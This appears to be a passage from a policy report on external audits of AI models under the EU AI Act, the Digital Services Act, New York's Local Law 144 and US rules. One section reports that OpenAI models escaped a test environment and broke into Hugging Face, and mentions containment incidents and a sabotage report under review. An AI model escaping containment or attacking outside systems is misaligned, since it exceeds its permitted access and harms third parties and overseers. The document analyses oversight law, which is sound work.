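Article 92 mentions access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention weights, so a company might have argued that it could withhold them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, makes that argument much weaker. The Commission may ask for access to source code, weights and the computers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It may ask for as much access as the company gives its own employees.

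This covers everything from black-box to white-box access. An evaluator could retrain the model, read its internal activity, or use the text-continuation tools that worked best in AuditBench, which most paying customers cannot use. But the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would need a reason to ask for weights if queries would be enough.

The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which should help keep their test questions secret. Evaluators working on the company's own servers would still find it hard to confirm that nobody kept a copy.

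### Who carries out the evaluation

The AI Office can do the audit itself, or the Commission, not the company, can choose independent experts to do it. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, pick from a standing list after an open call, or hire someone through the EU's ordinary purchasing rules.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff or resources, as well as contracts with the company under evaluation or any other AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. The company can object if it gives reasons, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or who fails to protect secrets.

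These rules could count against the people who know the subject best. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement with Anthropic to review the company's sabotage report, and that agreement is a contract with a developer. It would not automatically disqualify METR, since the Commission only has to take such contracts into account. But if the Commission reads the rule strictly, it may have to choose between experts with recent experience inside AI companies and experts with no ties to them.

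The Commission must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before. This is sensible because an evaluator can come to depend on a regulator for work, just as it can on a company.

### Secrets in the Commission's hands

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* reproduces the Act's confidentiality rule. Everyone who applies the Act must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. The exception comes from the EU's trade secrets directive, which protects some disclosures, for example by a person who reveals wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may request only data that they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The implementing regulation extends these duties to outside experts and tells the Commission to check an expert's security arrangements before appointing them.

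*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a general pattern in which more sensitive information goes to a narrower audience. Authorities get technical documentation, companies that build on the model get the information they need to do so, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can make a company justify its secrecy claims document by document. The company may also have to supply a redacted version with a short description of each redaction. If it doesn't, the Commission can treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also decide that the interest in disclosure outweighs the company's interest in secrecy, but it must warn the company and allow a week for objections. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily when it marked its redactions and let METR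 comment on them.

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. A company's secrets are therefore fairly safe, but the public may never learn what the evaluators found.

### What refusal costs

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models, withholds or falsifies information, refuses access to a model, or ignores an order to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

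Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in at most 50 pages plus supporting evidence. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings, and can keep a model off the market on an initial finding that the company has broken the law. For a developer in close competition with others, a few months off the European market could cost more than the fine.

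### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Article 92 allows the Commission to audit models but does not require that every model be audited. Routine external testing comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drew up in 2025 to show companies how they can comply with the Act. Companies can follow the Code or demonstrate compliance in another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

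Under that chapter, a company whose model has systemic risk must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to running its own tests. The company must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time, and must not store or analyse their test questions without permission. There are two exceptions.

The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has gone through the full process. The company has to show that the new model creates no materially different risks and is no more capable on the relevant tests. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could meet this condition, but a company's most capable new model normally could not.

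The second applies when the company has looked for a qualified evaluator early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and has not found one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In either case, the company must explain why it had no outside evaluator in the model report it sends to the AI Office.

The second exception is easier to abuse. Few organisations can test whether a leading model would commit sabotage or help with biological weapons, and a company might offer them poor terms and then claim that none was available. Whether the exception stays narrow depends on how closely the AI Office examines companies' explanations.

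The company also chooses the evaluator, so it can still pick a lenient one. The AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It discussed a draft with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should be free from a developer's managerial, operational or financial influence, and the financial part is demanding if the developer pays them. The participants wanted clearer criteria for financial and management independence, and the Office says its views may change.

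The Code also contains something close to the safe harbour that Shayne Longpre's group proposed in 2024. After release, companies should give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies should not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who test in good faith and follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data. This promise protects people who test models with systemic risk. A journalist who checks whether a chatbot gives the right election date would probably have to rely on other laws for protection.

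### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that it had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in French). More than 30 companies received requests, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. In a speech in October, Virkkunen said that the topics included "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

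In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the first three of the incidents that METR is now investigating. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, cited in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how the companies contain and test their models, and whether the break-ins had affected any organisations in the EU.

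On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. By that account, it had not yet demanded access to either company's models. Nobody knows how well Article 92 would work against a company that resists.

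### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Both companies could argue that the Act does not apply to what happened. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Another provision excludes research and testing before release. Huxiu's article calls this a structural gap, because the duties to document a model, test it and report incidents begin when a company places it on the market, and OpenAI's models were still in internal testing. Several lawyers made similar arguments in October.

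However, the Act requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. According to Stanciuc, the people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. She points out that a model OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. The Act's preamble partly supports her, because it treats a company's internal use of a model as outside the market only if that use is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. A model that helps build the next commercial model arguably fails the first condition.

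The exclusion for tests does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose. A model that attacked real websites after a configuration error let it reach the internet does not fit that definition well.

The case for covering a model seems fairly strong if a company's staff use it every day, but weak if it is experimental and nobody uses it outside a test. A court may have to decide where to draw the line. A company that keeps a powerful model in-house for longer may also delay compulsory audits of it.

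The same uncertainty affects incident reports. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but may not cover future incidents. If a company doesn't have to report an incident, the Commission may not learn that there is anything to evaluate.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

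The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) required regular audits before the AI Act did. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services create, for example to elections and children. They must also pay an independent auditor to check every year whether they comply.

The DSA limits some obvious conflicts of interest. An auditor cannot sell the company related services in the 12 months before or after the audit, and cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row. The fee must not depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. It later publishes the audit report, but may remove confidential parts. If the report is not positive, the company has a month to explain what it will do about the recommendations.

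But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, and the law does not specify how an auditor should test for something as vague as a risk to public debate. Bekavac and Mayer cite a warning that without concrete methods, such audits could become "audit-washing", in which a company buys the appearance of scrutiny.

The DSA partly makes up for this by letting researchers apply to a national regulator for data that a platform has not published. They must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and will publish their results free of charge. The platform can ask for changes to the request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create serious security weaknesses, but it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides whether the objection is reasonable. The law does not mention source code here. Bekavac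 and Mayer see nothing in it that rules out a request for code, although X published its own recommendation code voluntarily.

A separate rule covers data that is publicly visible on a platform. On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to this data. X's terms forbade even eligible researchers from scraping it. The Commission also cited the misleading design of X's paid checkmark and the poor quality of its public ad archive. The decision gives scraping audits of the largest platforms much better legal support in the EU than they have in the United States.

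The DSA gives less consistent support for audits of chatbots, because it mainly regulates services that pass on material from their users, and a chatbot writes its own answers. Stanusch and colleagues give Copilot in Bing as an example of a chatbot covered by the strict rules, because Bing is a very large search engine. Grok on X and Google's AI Overviews also belong to very large services, and the Commission has opened a formal investigation into the risks of Grok's deployment in the EU. Stanusch and colleagues consider the legal position of other chatbots unclear.

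OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. But the strict duties apply only once the Commission has designated a service as a very large platform or search engine. A company's audit duties for a chatbot can therefore depend on which service the chatbot is part of, even when the model and its faults are the same.

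### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is much narrower. An employer may not use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law applies both to the simple game-based models that pymetrics built and to a language model that scores résumés.

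The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or the seller, apart from the fee. The audit mostly consists of calculating selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity and comparing them, using the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it may then face claims under other discrimination laws. The audit doesn't cover age or disability.

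For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

Many of these employers may be obeying the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether that describes its hiring. If a language model ranks 1,000 résumés and a recruiter reads only the top 50, the employer can say that the recruiter decides, although the model has in effect rejected 950 people.

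Outsiders can't see how an employer uses its tools, so they can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one the law does not cover. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The 18 reports would mean that 45% complied if 40 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but only 9% if 200 did.

The discretion may also have distorted the published results. Nearly all the posted audits had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them and posted nothing.

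In December 2025, the New York state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years. One reason may be that few people know why a company turned them down. Another was that the city's helpline misdirected three quarters of the test calls the comptroller's staff made about such tools. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

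The city could fix its helpline fairly easily. The definition is a bigger problem, because an inspector would have to find out how much weight a recruiter gave to a score. A simpler rule would require an audit of any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses the score. This rule would cover some harmless tools, but outsiders could check whether employers had obeyed it.

The AI Act gives companies less discretion in this respect, since the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its developer disagrees. The research exemption could still give developers similar discretion, because they decide when to put a model on the market.

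### The United States in 2026

The US has no federal law that requires outside audits of language models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licence. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. After the forced withdrawal, a company may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could not judge how good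 the tests were.

Congress is considering AI safety bills but has not settled what qualifications auditors need. Anthropic circulated a draft there, which Politico published in October. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After safety advocates criticised the draft, Anthropic said it would revise parts of it. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, want auditors to be accredited. Not requiring a licence makes it easier to find enough evaluators, but also easier for a company to hire a friendly one.

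California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to report how far outside evaluators took part in testing each new model, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. An earlier California bill would have required yearly audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. According to a Huxiu article, an Illinois measure goes beyond SB 53 because it can be triggered by development as well as deployment and provides for yearly third-party audits.

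Governments can also use their position as customers to require audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of public contracts, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. This would not affect a company that sells nothing to the state, but few leading developers would want to give up public contracts.

| Rules | Who chooses the auditor | Who sees the result | What refusal can cost |
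|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | The Commission, with no duty to publish | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The AI Office, through the developer's report | Nothing under the Code itself, but the developer must show compliance with the Act in another way |
| Digital Services Act | The platform | Regulators, and the public with confidential parts removed | 6% of worldwide turnover |
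| Local Law 144 | The employer or the tool's seller | The public, as a summary | Up to $1,500 per violation, with each day counted separately |
| US federal framework | The government | The government | No stated penalty, though the government has other means of pressure |

The public has no right to see the result in the two cases where a government chooses the evaluator, and gets a report only where the audited company chose the auditor. A law could have the regulator choose the auditor and also require that at least a redacted report be published. Nothing in the AI Act prevents the Commission from publishing such a report voluntarily.
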